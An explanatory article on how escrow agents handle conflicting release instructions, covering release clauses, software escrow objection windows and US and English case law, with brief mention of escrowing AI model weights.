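# How escrow agents act when the parties give conflicting release instructions, and what a custodian of AI model weights should do

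## What an escrow agent is and why it may not choose between the parties

In an escrow, the parties to a deal hand something valuable to a neutral third party, the escrow agent, who keeps it until an agreed event happens and then delivers it as the parties agreed. Californian lawyers usually call the agent an "escrow holder", and English lawyers a "stakeholder". People use escrow when neither the buyer nor the seller wants to hand over the money or goods first.

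Suppose a house buyer offers a $20,000 deposit to show that the offer is serious. The seller will not take the house off the market for a bare promise, and the buyer will not pay the seller directly because the money might be hard to get back if the sale fell through. So the buyer pays a title company (a firm that checks who owns land and often handles closings), and both sides sign written instructions to pay the seller when the sale closes or return the money if the buyer cancels within 14 days. The buyer is the depositor, the seller is the beneficiary and the $20,000 is the stake. The closing of the sale is the release condition, the event that entitles the beneficiary to the stake. Later the seller will also deposit the deed, so each side will be the depositor of one thing and the beneficiary of another.

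Usually the sale closes and the title company pays the seller. Suppose instead that the buyer cancels on what the buyer counts as day 14 and the seller counts as day 15, and each writes to the title company claiming the $20,000. The company may well have a view about who is right, but if it pays out based on that view, it does so at its own risk.

### What the agent must do, and what it need not

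The agent works for both sides, which the law normally forbids when their interests conflict. Yeomans (2010), in *Escrow Agent Liability*, a paper for Texas property lawyers, quotes a court's remark that an escrow agent "necessarily serves two conflicting principals". Courts make this workable by limiting the agent's duties. In *Summit Financial Holdings, Ltd. v. Continental Lawyers Title Co.* (2002), the California Supreme Court limited the agency to carrying out each party's instructions. Because the agent has no wider duty to advance the buyer's interests, it does not betray the buyer by paying the seller when the instructions call for it.

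Within that small job, the agent must comply strictly with the instructions and use ordinary care. Strict compliance means paying the named person the named amount on the named event. Ordinary care applies to how the agent does this, such as waiting for the buyer's check to clear before paying anyone. Talkov Law's *Escrows Can Be Negligent, Even While Following Escrow Instructions* quotes the Californian standard of care, "reasonable skill and ordinary diligence", from a 1977 case. Texas courts require somewhat more, a "high degree of care" in looking after the money.

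Courts take the word "instruction" very literally. The California Court of Appeal's decision in *Claussen v. First American Title Guaranty Co.* (1986) depended on a phone call. A pension plan was lending $37,600 towards the purchase of a house in San Jose, on the understanding that the buyer was putting in about $60,000 of his own. An employee of the loan broker called the escrow agent and, by her account, asked whether the $60,000 was in escrow. The broker prepared the lender's written instructions the same day, and they did not mention a down payment. The agent later learned that the buyer would pay the seller outside escrow, and closed without telling the lender. The buyer defaulted on the loan.

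The trial court treated the phone call as an oral instruction and awarded the lender $64,978.95. The appeal court reversed, accepting that instructions can be oral but finding that a question is not an instruction, even when it reveals what the person asking expects. The lender could have protected itself with one sentence in its written instructions, though the result still seems harsh because the escrow officer knew about the $60,000 and knew it was not coming. An agent that had to work out which of a party's expectations were conditions would be supervising the deal, and the court held that an escrow agent has no general duty to "police the affairs of its depositors".

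*Summit* took the point further. A borrower owed $425,000 to a lender called Talbert, which had assigned the loan to Summit. When the borrower refinanced, the escrow agent knew about the assignment because it appeared in the agent's own title report. The agent followed its instructions and paid Talbert, which did not pass the money on. Summit sued the agent and won at trial, but the higher courts disagreed. Neither Talbert nor Summit was a party to the escrow, and the California Supreme Court declined to hold the agent liable to outsiders whose claims might conflict with the parties' instructions.

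Following instructions is not a complete defense, however. In a concurring opinion, Justice Werdegar wrote that if the borrower had been forced to pay the same loan twice, the agent might have been liable to the borrower, even though it had followed its instructions exactly. The majority also left room for cases with clear evidence of fraud. Outside such cases, the agent does not have to judge whether the bargain is a good one. The Illinois State Bar Association's summary of *231 W. Scott v. Lakeside Bank* (2017) describes a title company that held money for a construction project. An appeal court found that the company had no duty to inspect the builder's work, because the escrow agreement did not require it to.

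### Why the agent does not judge

An escrow agent's authority comes entirely from the parties' instructions, so it has no authority to act when the parties disagree about what those instructions now require. The California Department of Real Estate's *Escrow*, a chapter of guidance on property sales, says that the agent has no discretionary authority and must not exercise any. The agent does not mediate or arbitrate. If the parties cannot settle a dispute, it may ask a court to settle it through a lawsuit called interpleader.

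There is also a practical reason, which the court gave in *Lee v. Title Insurance and Trust Company* (1968). The buyers of a California property complained that their escrow agent knew others in the deal were defrauding them and said nothing. The court assumed for the sake of argument that this was true and still found no duty to speak. It reasoned that if agents had such a duty, one who heard something suspicious would have to decide whether to believe it. The victim could sue an agent who stayed silent, and everybody could sue one who passed on a false report, so no prudent person would take the job.

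The same reasoning applies more strongly to a disputed release. In *Claussen* the agent's escrow fee was $336, and the trial judgment was almost two hundred times as large. An agent earns nothing extra for picking the right side in a dispute, but if it picks the wrong side, it has broken its duty of strict compliance and may have to replace the stake with its own money.

The rule against judging cannot be absolute, because every escrow agent has to decide whether the release condition has occurred. A clerk can check whether a check has cleared or a county office has recorded a deed. But deciding whether a seller "substantially performed" takes judgment, and an agent that accepts such a condition has no safe way to tell when to release the stake.

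### Trustee, agent or mere depositary

Courts have never agreed on how to classify an escrow agent. The Florida District Court of Appeal, in *SMP, Ltd. v. Syprett, Meshad* (1991), said that escrow does not fit neatly within the rules of contract, agency or trust. New York courts hold that the agent becomes a trustee for anyone with a beneficial interest in the property. California and Texas call the agent a fiduciary, meaning someone who owes another person loyalty and good faith beyond what a contract requires. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2006) added that these duties are strictly limited to the escrow role. English law differs for money deposits. The Court of Appeal's *Yee Shi Yin v 174 Law Solicitors Limited* (2023) repeated an earlier judge's description of the relationship between the stakeholder, who holds the deposit, and the depositors as "contractual, not fiduciary", and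 close to that of a bank with its customer.

Whether an escrow agent is classed as a mere depositary or a limited agent makes little difference to whether it may choose between the parties. The *Lee* court considered both views and found that under either one, the holder is not liable for a loss caused by following its instructions. The classification does matter in other situations, most of all when the agent notices signs of fraud.

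Arizona's rules for escrow agents are among the more demanding. According to *Maxfield v. Martin*, an Arizona appeal decision, an escrow agent has two specific fiduciary duties: to comply strictly with the agreement, and to disclose facts that a reasonable agent would see as evidence of fraud on a party. The Arizona Supreme Court considered the duty to disclose in *Manley v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1991). A couple sold a house and a bar for $500,000 and agreed that a new loan to the buyer would rank ahead of their own claim on the property, on the understanding that the buyer would spend the loan on building work. The escrow officer discovered that the buyer meant to use it for the down payment instead, which left more debt on the property than it was worth. Her company had a policy against handling such deals because of the potential for fraud. She told the sellers' real estate agent, who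 was arguably working for the buyer too, and went ahead with the deal. The buyer defaulted after eight monthly payments. The court held that a jury could find that she had a duty to disclose, and that telling the real estate agent had not been enough.

Elsewhere the duty is weaker or unclear. Parsons Behle's *An Escrow Agent's Duty to Disclose Fraud*, an article by a Utah law firm, describes the duty as uncertain in that state and lists California and Arizona as states that require disclosure. California law is less clear than this suggests. The state's Supreme Court in *Summit* cited *Lee* to support the view that clear evidence of fraud changes the agent's obligations, but the *Lee* court had assumed that the agent knew of a fraud and still found no duty to disclose it. Even in Arizona, the agent does not decide whether fraud occurred. It must pass on suspicious facts but need not investigate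 whether the suspicion is correct, according to the law firm Riker Danzig's summary of a 2024 decision there.

The label also affects which claims a wronged party can bring and how hard they are to win. In New York, the party can sue for breach of fiduciary duty as well as breach of contract. In Texas, Yeomans explains, the standard jury question puts the burden on the agent to show that it complied with its fiduciary duty. One Texas court also stressed that fiduciary duties arise by law rather than by contract, which is troublesome for agents who rely on contract terms that free them from liability for mistakes (exculpation clauses).

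Agency and trust law can add duties that are not in the agreement. In *SMP* a law firm held a tenant's shares as security for building costs. The landlord wrote to the firm in August 1987, telling it to sell some of them. The firm apparently believed that it had no power to sell, and allegedly did not reply until it went to court in November. By then the stock market had crashed and the shares, the landlord alleged, were almost worthless. The Florida District Court of Appeal agreed that the firm had no duty to sell on one party's instruction, but held that it did have a duty to answer the letter.

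### Why one party cannot change the instructions

The landlord's letter was not a valid order because it came from only one party. The California Department of Real Estate explains that once both parties have signed joint instructions, neither can change them alone, but the two together can change them at any time. Under the Massachusetts guideline *RE84RC13*, neither party can revoke an escrow alone either, and any amendment needs the agreement of both buyer and seller. Underwood writes in *What Are Escrow Instructions?* that an amendment should be in writing and be signed by everyone who signed the original.

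This follows from the purpose of an escrow. If the buyer in the house sale could recall the $20,000 with a letter, the seller would have no more security than if the money had stayed in the buyer's account, and if the seller could claim it with a letter, the buyer would have no more security than if the seller had been paid on the first day. The Idaho judges in *Foreman v. Todd* relied on the same reasoning about deeds in a Kansas decision. Under that reasoning, a deed held by the seller's agent has never left the seller, while one held by the buyer's agent has already reached the buyer.

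The rule has limited exceptions. A party who signs first can back out until the other signs. One party can also waive a condition if doing so does not hurt the other. For example, a buyer can waive a roof inspection but not the requirement to pay.

The parties can do much more together than either can alone, and their joint consent can hurt people who relied on the written conditions for protection. In *Yee Shi Yin*, investors had bought units in a planned 366-unit development in Liverpool, typically paying deposits of 50% to 80% of the price. A firm of solicitors held the deposits. The sale contracts barred it from releasing any money until a company representing the buyers had a first-ranking charge over the site, which would have put the buyers ahead of other lenders. The company only ever had a second-ranking charge, but the solicitors released the money anyway. The developer finished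 none of the units, and the buyers got nothing back. The Court of Appeal agreed that the condition had not been met but ruled against the buyers because their company and the developer had both consented to the release. The individual buyers had, in effect, given the company the power to consent for them.

### Where people use escrow

Most of these cases concern land, but Stimmel Law notes that escrow is not limited to real estate. In property sales, the agent holds deposits, deeds and loan money. When one company buys another, the agent typically holds part of the purchase price for an agreed period, in case the seller's promises about the business turn out to be false. In software escrow, the agent holds source code, the human-readable form of a program, which the maker deposits so that a customer can keep the software running if the maker goes bankrupt or stops supporting it.

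An AI developer could deposit a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a usable copy run it, with a custodian on similar terms. If the developer and the beneficiary gave the custodian opposite instructions, how far should it defer to a ruling on who is right, and how far should it freeze the weights during the dispute?

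## Writing the release clause before there is a dispute

How long a disputed stake stays frozen depends largely on the release clause, the part of the escrow agreement that lists what the agent must receive before handing the stake over. The parties write this clause while they still get along, though some never write one. The North Carolina State Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, considered a house sale in which the buyer's lawyer held back $2,000 of the price until the seller finished some repairs. Nobody put the terms in writing, and after doing some work the seller demanded the money, while the buyer called the repairs shoddy and told the lawyer not to pay. The Bar concluded that if the lawyer could not tell whether the seller had met the condition, he had to keep the money until both sides agreed or a court ordered a release, though a lawsuit might well have cost more than $2,000.

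A written release clause can improve on this. The main types differ in which party can block a release and which party bears the losses from a delay.

### What can trigger a release

The strictest clause requires a joint instruction, signed by both parties. BIMCO, a shipping industry association, publishes the *Standard Escrow Agreement for Disputes* (2017) for companies already in a dispute. The defendant pays the disputed sum into escrow, and in return the claimant stops seeking other security for its claim. The agent pays out when it receives a letter with both signatures, or a final judgment or arbitration award that nobody can appeal. Either party can block payment by not signing, even if it has no argument. The delay hurts the party with the better claim, which is waiting for its money, although any interest the account earns is added to the sum in escrow.

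Many agreements therefore let one party demand the stake on its own. The agent notifies the other party and releases the stake unless that party objects within a fixed number of days, called the objection window. A party that has gone bankrupt or stopped opening its mail can no longer block a release by doing nothing, but one letter of objection is usually enough to block it. Windows vary a lot, and a share escrow in Law Insider's *Common use of Terms of Escrow Clause in Contracts*, a page from a database of contract clauses, allows only three business days. The party demanding the stake has to wait until the window closes or, if the other party objects, until the dispute ends.

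Another option is to release the stake when the agent receives certain documents, which it checks only on their face. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, used this method for the .xxx domain. Under ICANN's *Registry Data Escrow Agreement* (2011), the company running .xxx had to deposit a full copy of its database every week and the changes on the other days. ICANN could obtain the data by sending the agent a written notice that, for example, the company's contract had ended or the company had gone bankrupt. With the notice, ICANN had to send delivery instructions, a statement that it had already notified the company, and a promise to use the data only as the contract allowed. The agent then had five business days to deliver. The company could object only in the 30 days after the release, and its objection "shall not delay release". If the company won the dispute, ICANN had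 to return or destroy the data.

Under this clause the depositor cannot block the release through the agent, and it bears the loss from a wrongful one. ICANN presumably accepted this because people's websites depend on the registry data, so even a short gap would do damage. A later ICANN clause, in Law Insider's *Common use of Release of Deposits Clause in Contracts*, cut the delivery time to 24 hours. The arrangement works best when the beneficiary can give back what it received. Destroying a copy of a database puts the registry company roughly where it was before, but destroying a copy of secret source code doesn't remove what a competitor learned by studying it.

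Document clauses also need to free the agent from investigating anything beyond the documents themselves. One in Law Insider's *Claims and Payment; Release from Escrow* relieves the agent of any duty to determine whether a release notice complies with the indenture, the separate contract that sets the terms for sending it. Without such wording, an agent that intended only to check that the required documents had arrived could end up having to interpret a contract between other parties.

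A clause can also set a fixed date for release. FindLaw's *Form of Escrow Agreement* (2011) comes from the sale of Destron Fearing, in which Wells Fargo held $3.7 million of the purchase price. Within five business days of a set date in 2012, the bank had to pay the seller whatever was left, minus the amount of any pending claims. The buyer could block payment only by making a claim, and only up to the amount it claimed. The seller therefore went without the disputed money while a claim was pending, and the buyer had some reason to claim too much, although the agreement required it to claim in good faith.

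Some clauses that look like this one set a date but still depend on a joint instruction. In Law Insider's *PRF Escrow Amount Sample Clauses*, the buyer's and sellers' representatives must give the agent that instruction within three business days of the first anniversary of the sale. If one refuses to sign, it has presumably broken its contract with the other side, but the agent still cannot pay.

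Finally, nearly all of these agreements allow release based on a ruling. Depending on which rulings the clause accepts, the loser may be able to delay the release until an appeal ends.

### The software escrow procedure, step by step

Software escrow usually relies on an objection window. The *Agenda* (2018) of the Louisiana legislature's Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget includes a standard three-party form from Iron Mountain, then a software escrow agent. (NCC Group later bought that business, according to its *Escrow protection for licensees*.) The form names as depositor IGT Global Solutions, which was licensing video gaming software to the state police.

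The procedure starts when the beneficiary asks Iron Mountain to release the software. The request must rest on one of four release conditions: a breach that forces the beneficiary to take over the software maker's work, the maker's failure to carry on business normally, the appointment of a receiver or similar official, or bankruptcy. The beneficiary does not have to send proof, and Iron Mountain does not have to check whether the condition has occurred. Within five business days, Iron Mountain sends notice of the request to the person the maker has authorized to handle the escrow.

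The maker then has 20 business days from the day Iron Mountain mails the notice to send "Contrary Instructions", a written statement that the release condition has not occurred or that the maker has cured it. The statement must be on company letterhead and have an authorized signature, but it need not include reasons or evidence. The deadline seems negotiable, since an otherwise similar clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Contrary Instructions Clause in Contracts* allows 10 business days.

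If the maker does not answer in time, the form authorizes Iron Mountain to release the software but sets no deadline for the release. If the maker does object, Iron Mountain forwards the objection to the beneficiary, tells both sides that they have a dispute to resolve, and keeps the software. The hold ends when the parties give a joint instruction, the maker withdraws its objection, the dispute procedure produces a result, or a court with jurisdiction issues an order.

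Disputes go to arbitration in Boston. Each side appoints an arbitrator, and those two choose a third person to decide the case alone. The form limits briefs to ten pages and the hearing to two days, which should keep the case short once it starts, but it sets no deadline for starting the arbitration or reaching a decision. The maker and the beneficiary each pay half of Iron Mountain's costs, and the winner can recover its half and its legal fees from the loser. Iron Mountain can also take the dispute to court at any point.

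Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021) covers software that the maker runs on cloud servers. It requires more of the customer at the start. An officer of the customer must make a sworn or notarized declaration that the maker has defaulted, with a reasonably detailed list of the circumstances and supporting facts. The maker then has ten business days to object, which it can do with an unsworn, one-sentence certificate that the default never happened or that the maker has cured it.

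If the maker objects, either side can request arbitration within the next ten business days. An arbitrator in Atlanta then decides, on paper and without a hearing, only whether the maker was in default when it sent its objection. A maker that fixes the problem during the objection window could therefore defeat a demand that was justified when the customer made it. The loser pays the arbitrator's fees, but each side pays its own lawyers.

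Escrow for AI models follows the same pattern. *What is AI escrow?*, by Codekeeper, which sells the service, describes a process in which the agent notifies the depositor, allows time for a dispute and then delivers the deposit, which can include model weights.

### New York house deposits

The standard New York house contract, the New York State Bar Association's *Residential Contract of Sale*, has the seller's lawyer hold the buyer's deposit and sets a window for objecting to its release. If the sale falls through, either side can demand the money. The lawyer must promptly notify the other side, which has ten business days to object. If no objection arrives, the lawyer is "authorized and directed" to pay. If one does, the lawyer holds the money until both parties direct otherwise or a court issues a final judgment that can't be appealed. New York courts have dealt with other contracts that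 use nearly the same words.

In the software forms only the customer can demand a release, so only the maker can lose by failing to respond. Under the New York contract, both the buyer and the seller run that risk. Iron Mountain's form permits a release if the maker doesn't respond, while the New York contract uses the word "directed", which requires one. The person who demanded the money therefore has a much stronger complaint if the lawyer keeps holding it.

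In New York, however, payment is not guaranteed even if the other party does not object. The same paragraph lets the lawyer keep holding the deposit if "for any other reason" he decides in good faith not to pay. He can also deposit the money with the local court clerk at any time, which ends his responsibility for it.

If the buyer and seller arguing over the $20,000 deposit had used this contract, the seller's lawyer would have been holding the money. The buyer's demand would have started the ten days, and the seller would only have needed to send an objection. The contract even lets the lawyer represent the seller in the dispute over the deposit while still holding it. The North Carolina State Bar takes the opposite view, that a lawyer must be impartial while he is the escrow agent and must give up that role before taking a side.

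### One demand, with and without an objection

Suppose a hospital uses scheduling software from a small company, and the company stops fixing serious faults. Their escrow agreement follows the Escrow London form. On Friday, July 16, 2027, the hospital gives the company written notice of the failure, and the company has ten business days to correct it. The company does nothing, and the period ends on July 30. The hospital then demands the source code.

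| Date in 2027 | If the company never objects | If it objects on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, August 2 | The hospital sends its sworn declaration, and the agent emails a copy to the company. | The same. |
| Monday, August 16 | The objection window closes. | The company emails a certificate denying the default. The agent forwards it to the hospital and keeps the code. |
| Tuesday, August 17 | The agent's ten business days to release the code begin. | The hospital requests arbitration. |
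| Monday, August 30 | The hospital has the code by the end of the day. | The hospital is still waiting. Had it not acted earlier, this would be its last day to request arbitration. |
| Tuesday, August 31 | The hospital's programmers can work on the faults. | Both sides must have sent the arbitrator their papers. |
| Afterwards | The escrow has done its job. | The form sets no deadline for the arbitrator's decision. |

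If the company stays silent, the hospital knows on August 2 that it will have the code within four weeks. If the company objects, the hospital has no date, even though it makes no mistakes and requests arbitration the next morning. The objection has this effect even if it is false and implausible.

The hospital would be worse off if neither side requested arbitration by August 30, because the form does not specify what happens next. The agent would keep the code until it received a joint instruction or an arbitration result, but the deadline for requesting arbitration would have passed. The hospital might send a new demand, but the company could answer it with the same certificate. Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* (2020), the British version, allows 30 business days to request arbitration, which makes a missed deadline less likely, but it also does not specify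 what happens after one.

Even without an objection, release would take longer under the Iron Mountain form in the Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget file. If the hospital made its demand on August 2 and the agent used its full five business days, the notice would go out on August 9. The agent could release the code only after the company's 20 business days ended on September 7, allowing for Labor Day.

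Objection windows are still useful because some demands are false, and a software maker would be foolish to deposit its most valuable secret if a customer could get it just by claiming a breach. The window also works well when the maker has collapsed and nobody is left to object, which is the case people usually have in mind when they buy software escrow. It works badly when the maker is still in business and denies the breach. For a customer in that position, whether it relies on escrow for software or for access to an AI model, the promise of release may amount to little more than a right to start arbitration.

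### Keeping a bare objection from freezing everything

The parties could require the maker to support any objection with a sworn statement from one of its officers that responds to each alleged default and attaches the documents the maker relies on. Under the Escrow London form, the customer already has to give a similar statement. This requirement would discourage some objections, because people are more careful about what they swear to, and the arbitrator would have the maker's grounds and documents on the first day.

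Somebody has to decide whether an objection is good enough, but it should not be the agent. Under the British Escrow London form, the agent has no duty to determine the facts in a certificate, and most agents would insist on something similar. So the clause should require only things a clerk can check, such as an officer's signature, a notary's stamp and a numbered answer to each numbered allegation. An objection that lacked any of these would not count, but one that had them all would still freeze the stake, however weak its reasons were.

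Partial release does more to reduce the harm. The FindLaw form from the Destron Fearing sale required the buyer to explain each claim in reasonable detail and state its dollar amount. The seller then had 30 calendar days to dispute all or part of it. If the seller disputed only part, the bank had to pay the buyer the undisputed amount as soon as reasonably practicable and hold the rest of the claim. If the buyer claimed $900,000 and the seller disputed $600,000 of it, for example, the buyer would promptly get $300,000. If the dispute was still unresolved on the fixed release date, the seller would get $2.8 million of the original $3.7 million, and the disputed $600,000 would stay in escrow (ignoring interest and fees).

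Source code is harder to divide than money because half a program is usually useless. But a software deposit often contains more than code. Under the Escrow London form, it also includes a copy of the customer's own data, and an objection freezes the whole deposit. The hospital in the example could not get its own scheduling records from the agent because of a dispute over who should have the source code. It is hard to see what legitimate interest the company has in blocking access to those records, and a sentence releasing the customer's data on demand would solve the problem.

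The parties can also agree on a default outcome that takes effect if nobody goes to court or arbitration by a set date. In *Turofsky v Sukoff* (2018), a trial court in Brooklyn (the Supreme Court, Kings County) enforced one. Turofsky had agreed to buy two houses, with a $25,000 deposit on each. If the deposits were disputed, he had to sue within 90 days of the notice of dispute. Otherwise, the escrow agent could pay the sellers without telling him.

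The sellers cancelled on August 22, 2017, and announced that they were keeping the deposits. Turofsky's lawyer demanded the money eight days later, but Turofsky did not sue until December 3, 103 days after the sellers' notice. The court let the sellers keep both deposits. It also found that Turofsky had broken the contracts by not filing a formal rezoning application in time, so he might have lost anyway. But under the contracts, the deposits were to be returned if either side cancelled because the rezoning was not viable, and the court held on that point that he had sued too late, so the deadline seems to have decided who got the money.

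The case also shows why the clause should name the exact event that starts the deadline period. The court counted from the sellers' cancellation notice. Turofsky could have argued that the dispute began only with his lawyer's reply on August 30, though even then he would have missed the deadline by five days. In a closer case, the parties would also have fought over which date applied.

Some agreements contain default outcomes that the parties may not have noticed. Under the agreement in the Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget file, Iron Mountain can end the agreement after the first year with 60 days' notice. If it receives no joint instruction within those 60 days, it returns any physical deposit to the software maker and erases any electronic one. If Iron Mountain gave notice, a maker that had objected to a release could therefore prevent it by refusing to sign a joint instruction.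 The customer could reply that the release procedure requires Iron Mountain to keep storing a disputed deposit, but the form does not state which provision prevails. Under the British Escrow London form, the customer loses its rights under the escrow if the maker tells the agent that the software contract has ended and the customer does not dispute this within 30 days of the agent's notice.

Whoever writes a default outcome has to decide which side must act to avoid it. In Turofsky's contracts it was the buyer, who was trying to get his money back. For software, it probably makes more sense to put the burden on the maker, so that its objection lapses unless it starts arbitration within, say, 15 business days. A maker that has collapsed will not have objected, and one that believes its objection is valid can afford to file a short claim. The rule would mainly affect makers that object only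 to delay the release. It would be unfair to a maker whose customer repeatedly sends false demands, because the maker would have to start an arbitration each time. The clause should therefore also make the loser pay the winner's costs, including legal fees.

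## What the agent does when conflicting instructions arrive

When the buyer and the seller in the house sale both write to claim the $20,000, the title company should confirm that each letter is genuine and comes from someone with authority, and decide whether the letters conflict. Before it involves a court, it should also notify both sides, stop any payment, ask for a joint instruction, keep a record and set a date for going to court. These steps come from a handful of rulings and statutes, and most of the rulings are about agents who skipped a step.

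If a payment is already under way, the agent has to stop it without waiting for the other steps. Holding a bank transfer for an afternoon while somebody checks a letter does little harm, but the company may never recover money it has sent to the wrong person.

### Checking the instructions

A genuine letter can come from someone with no right to send it. An escrow officer generally can't infer a person's authority from that person's own conduct, and has to confirm it with whoever supposedly granted it. In 2015 Stewart Title, one of the largest American escrow companies, was holding money for the purchase of 17 hotels. Rone Oren, a businessman who was not a party to the purchase contract, kept sending it release instructions. His written authority to act for the buyer was a memo that the buyer's manager had addressed to him, and he forwarded it himself. In *Silverlake Park, LLC v. Stewart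 Title Guaranty Company* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California found that the company should have asked whom Oren represented.

The title company in the house sale should compare the signatures on the two letters with those on the original instructions. If a relative, a lawyer or a business partner has signed instead, it should call the buyer or seller and ask whether that person has authority to act for them. It should use a phone number it already has on file, because a forged letter would list the forger's number.

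The company then has to work out what kind of problem it has. Even a single instruction can cause trouble if it has two possible meanings, as Judge Krucker (1970) explained for the Arizona Court of Appeals in *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co*. William Gardenhire and his former wife had sold some land, and the buyers were paying $200 or more a month. He instructed the escrow agent to pay his share of each monthly payment to his former wife as child support. In 1963 the buyers paid off the remaining $9,749.31 all at once, and the agent sent her that too. The following year Gardenhire learned that the children were in foster homes and tried to cancel his instruction, but the agent had no payments left to make.

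The court ruled against the agent, even though nobody had objected when it paid and its reading of the instruction was not absurd. An agent who ought to notice that an instruction has two meanings normally has no authority to pick one and must ask the person who gave it, which in this case would have taken only a phone call.

Two letters can also contradict each other without creating a conflict for the agent. Justice Devens (2026), in *Yamaguchi v. Title Guaranty Escrow Services, Inc*, described such a case for the Hawai'i Supreme Court. Naho Yamaguchi had paid about $592,400 towards a $1.18 million apartment in Waikiki and then missed the closing payment. On March 7, 2016, the developer wrote to her, with a copy to the escrow company, that it was ending the contract and keeping 15% of the price. On March 25 it wrote again, this time to say that it was keeping everything. The company paid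 the developer the $250,014.39 still in escrow. (The rest had already gone to the developer for construction costs, as the agreement allowed.)

An intermediate appeals court thought the company might have broken its duty by paying after it received conflicting instructions. The Hawai'i Supreme Court disagreed, because the escrow agreement required the company to treat all of a defaulting buyer's money as the developer's, and neither letter changed that. The company was right to pay the developer even though the developer was not entitled to keep the money, which an arbitrator's award of $412,750.90 to Yamaguchi against the developer had established. Yamaguchi also had to pay the company's legal fees, and a later ruling, available on FindLaw, upheld that order. An agent who receives two inconsistent letters should therefore check each against the agreement before trying to compare the two.

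An instruction plainly outside the agreement is easier to deal with. If the buyer asks the title company to lend the $20,000 to a cousin until closing, the company should refuse, because neither party can change the instructions alone. It should still reply to the buyer. The Florida law firm that did not answer a landlord's letter about falling shares had a duty to reply, even though it had no duty to sell the shares.

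### Stopping the release and writing to both sides

An escrow agent can stop a release quickly without delaying it for long. On March 24, 2015, Oren told Stewart Title's escrow officer, Sandy Hale, to release $1.5 million. The buyer's manager then emailed her that the instruction was "null and void", even though he had signed it. Hale held the money immediately. The manager withdrew his objection the next day, and she paid. But the judge noted that she had apparently never asked what the seller thought, and an agent that hears from only one side can't tell whether a dispute is over.

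The title company should therefore send the buyer and the seller the same letter on the same day. It should enclose both demands and explain that it is holding the $20,000 and will pay it out on a joint instruction or a court order. It shouldn't comment on whether the buyer cancelled on day 14 or day 15, because even a casual remark that the notice looked late would give the buyer grounds to accuse the company of taking sides. The company can also enclose a joint instruction with the amounts left blank, so the parties can easily split the deposit if neither wants to pay lawyers.

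An escrow agent must be impartial even after working for one of the parties. The North Carolina State Bar required this of the lawyer holding the $2,000 for house repairs, although he had told the seller before closing that he represented only the buyer.

The same opinion limits when the lawyer should freeze the money, because he has to pay if he can tell that the seller has met the condition. A buyer who calls the repairs shoddy raises a factual dispute that the lawyer may be unable to settle, while a buyer who admits the repairs are fine and still wants to keep the $2,000 presumably does not. But under many written clauses with an objection window, an objection alone is enough to freeze the money.

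Meanwhile, the company should keep every letter, note the time of each call and write down its questions and the answers. The *Silverlake* judge observed that such a record would have helped Stewart Title even if the people deceiving Hale had lied to her convincingly, because it would have shown that she acted reasonably on what she knew. The record hurts an agent that behaves badly, as it did when a court reviewed a California lawyer's faxes.

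### The lawyer who closed anyway

In *Virtanen v. O'Connell*, Justice Moore (2006) wrote for the California Court of Appeal about a sale of shares in Burstein Technologies, which was developing compact discs for medical tests. In April 2001 Jorma Virtanen, the company's chief scientist, agreed to sell 1.4 million of his shares for $1.75 million. The buyer, a company that chief executive Richard Burstein had set up with another director, was to pay $70,000 at closing and the rest in installments.

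Virtanen's lawyer sent the share certificates to Christopher O'Connell, the buyer's lawyer, who had agreed to act as escrow agent. The cover letter told O'Connell to hold them until three conditions were met:

1. O'Connell had the fully signed closing documents and permission to hand over the originals.
2. Virtanen had confirmed to O'Connell that he had received the $70,000.
3. The certificates had gone to another firm, Guzik & Associates, which would hold them under a separate escrow agreement while the buyer paid the installments.

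Virtanen's lawyer then left for a vacation in Florida.

The buyer still had not paid on April 30, when Virtanen sent Burstein a notice of rescission, cancelling the sale, and demanded his certificates back. O'Connell heard about the notice late that day and received his own copy by fax at 9:52 the next morning. At 3:41 that afternoon, he faxed a letter announcing that the sale had closed. The $70,000 did not reach Virtanen's bank account until 4:39. Six minutes later, Virtanen received a package from O'Connell containing a promissory note with payment dates Virtanen had never accepted. One of the changes moved a $350,000 payment into the next calendar year, which Virtanen said would have raised his taxes.

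O'Connell still had the certificates in his office on May 2, so he could have backed out. Virtanen's new lawyer wrote and phoned that day to warn him not to transfer them. O'Connell answered that Virtanen could either agree that the sale had closed or file a lawsuit. He then sent the certificates to Burstein Technologies, which handled its own share transfers, with instructions to reissue 1.4 million shares in the buyer's name. Virtanen sued the next day and soon obtained an order blocking the transfer.

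On appeal, O'Connell accepted that an agent with competing demands must either hold the property or interplead it, which means handing it to a court and making the claimants argue there. He argued that he had done the "functional equivalent" of interpleader because he had expected Virtanen to sue promptly, which would bring the same dispute before a judge. He also pointed to a California law that lets a shareholder ask a company not to register a transfer.

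The argument failed because interpleader protects the property while the court decides, and O'Connell's method put it at risk. He sent the shares towards one side and left the other to get to court in time to stop the transfer. If Virtanen had been slower, somebody could have bought the shares in good faith, and Virtanen might never have got them back. The closing probably also made a settlement less likely. Moore reasoned that people are usually more willing to compromise while their deal is still in escrow than after one of them feels victimized and has hired a litigator. O'Connell acknowledged that his clients had fought hard against Virtanen's request for an injunction, and that this had taken considerably more effort than answering an interpleader suit would have.

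O'Connell's other main defense was loyalty to his clients, who wanted the sale to go through. The court was willing to believe that they had told him to close, but he had also accepted a duty to Virtanen when he took the certificates. A lawyer who can't fulfill both duties can interplead, or decline to be the escrow agent in the first place.

The jury found against O'Connell and his law firm by ten votes to two and set damages at $2,275,000. The trial court subtracted the $290,000 settlement Virtanen had reached with Burstein and the buyer, leaving a judgment of $1,985,000, more than the full sale price. Virtanen eventually got most of his shares back, but by then they may have been worthless. An investor who would have paid $1.75 a share for all of them in 2001 no longer wanted any at the end of 2002.

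The appeal court upheld the award as damages for conversion, the wrongful exercise of control over someone else's property. Good faith is ordinarily no defense to conversion, so an agent that honestly believes it is paying the right person can still be liable. The jury had also voted seven to five for punitive damages, two votes short of the number required. The appeal court ordered a new trial on punitive damages against O'Connell personally.

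An agent may even face a claim from the side it favored. In one case, defendants accused of keeping wrongly transferred share certificates blamed the agents for the transfer. A federal appeals court ruled in July 2026 that the defendants could seek contribution from those agents, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *Conversion Is Strict Liability Tort for Which Apportionment Is Available* (2026).

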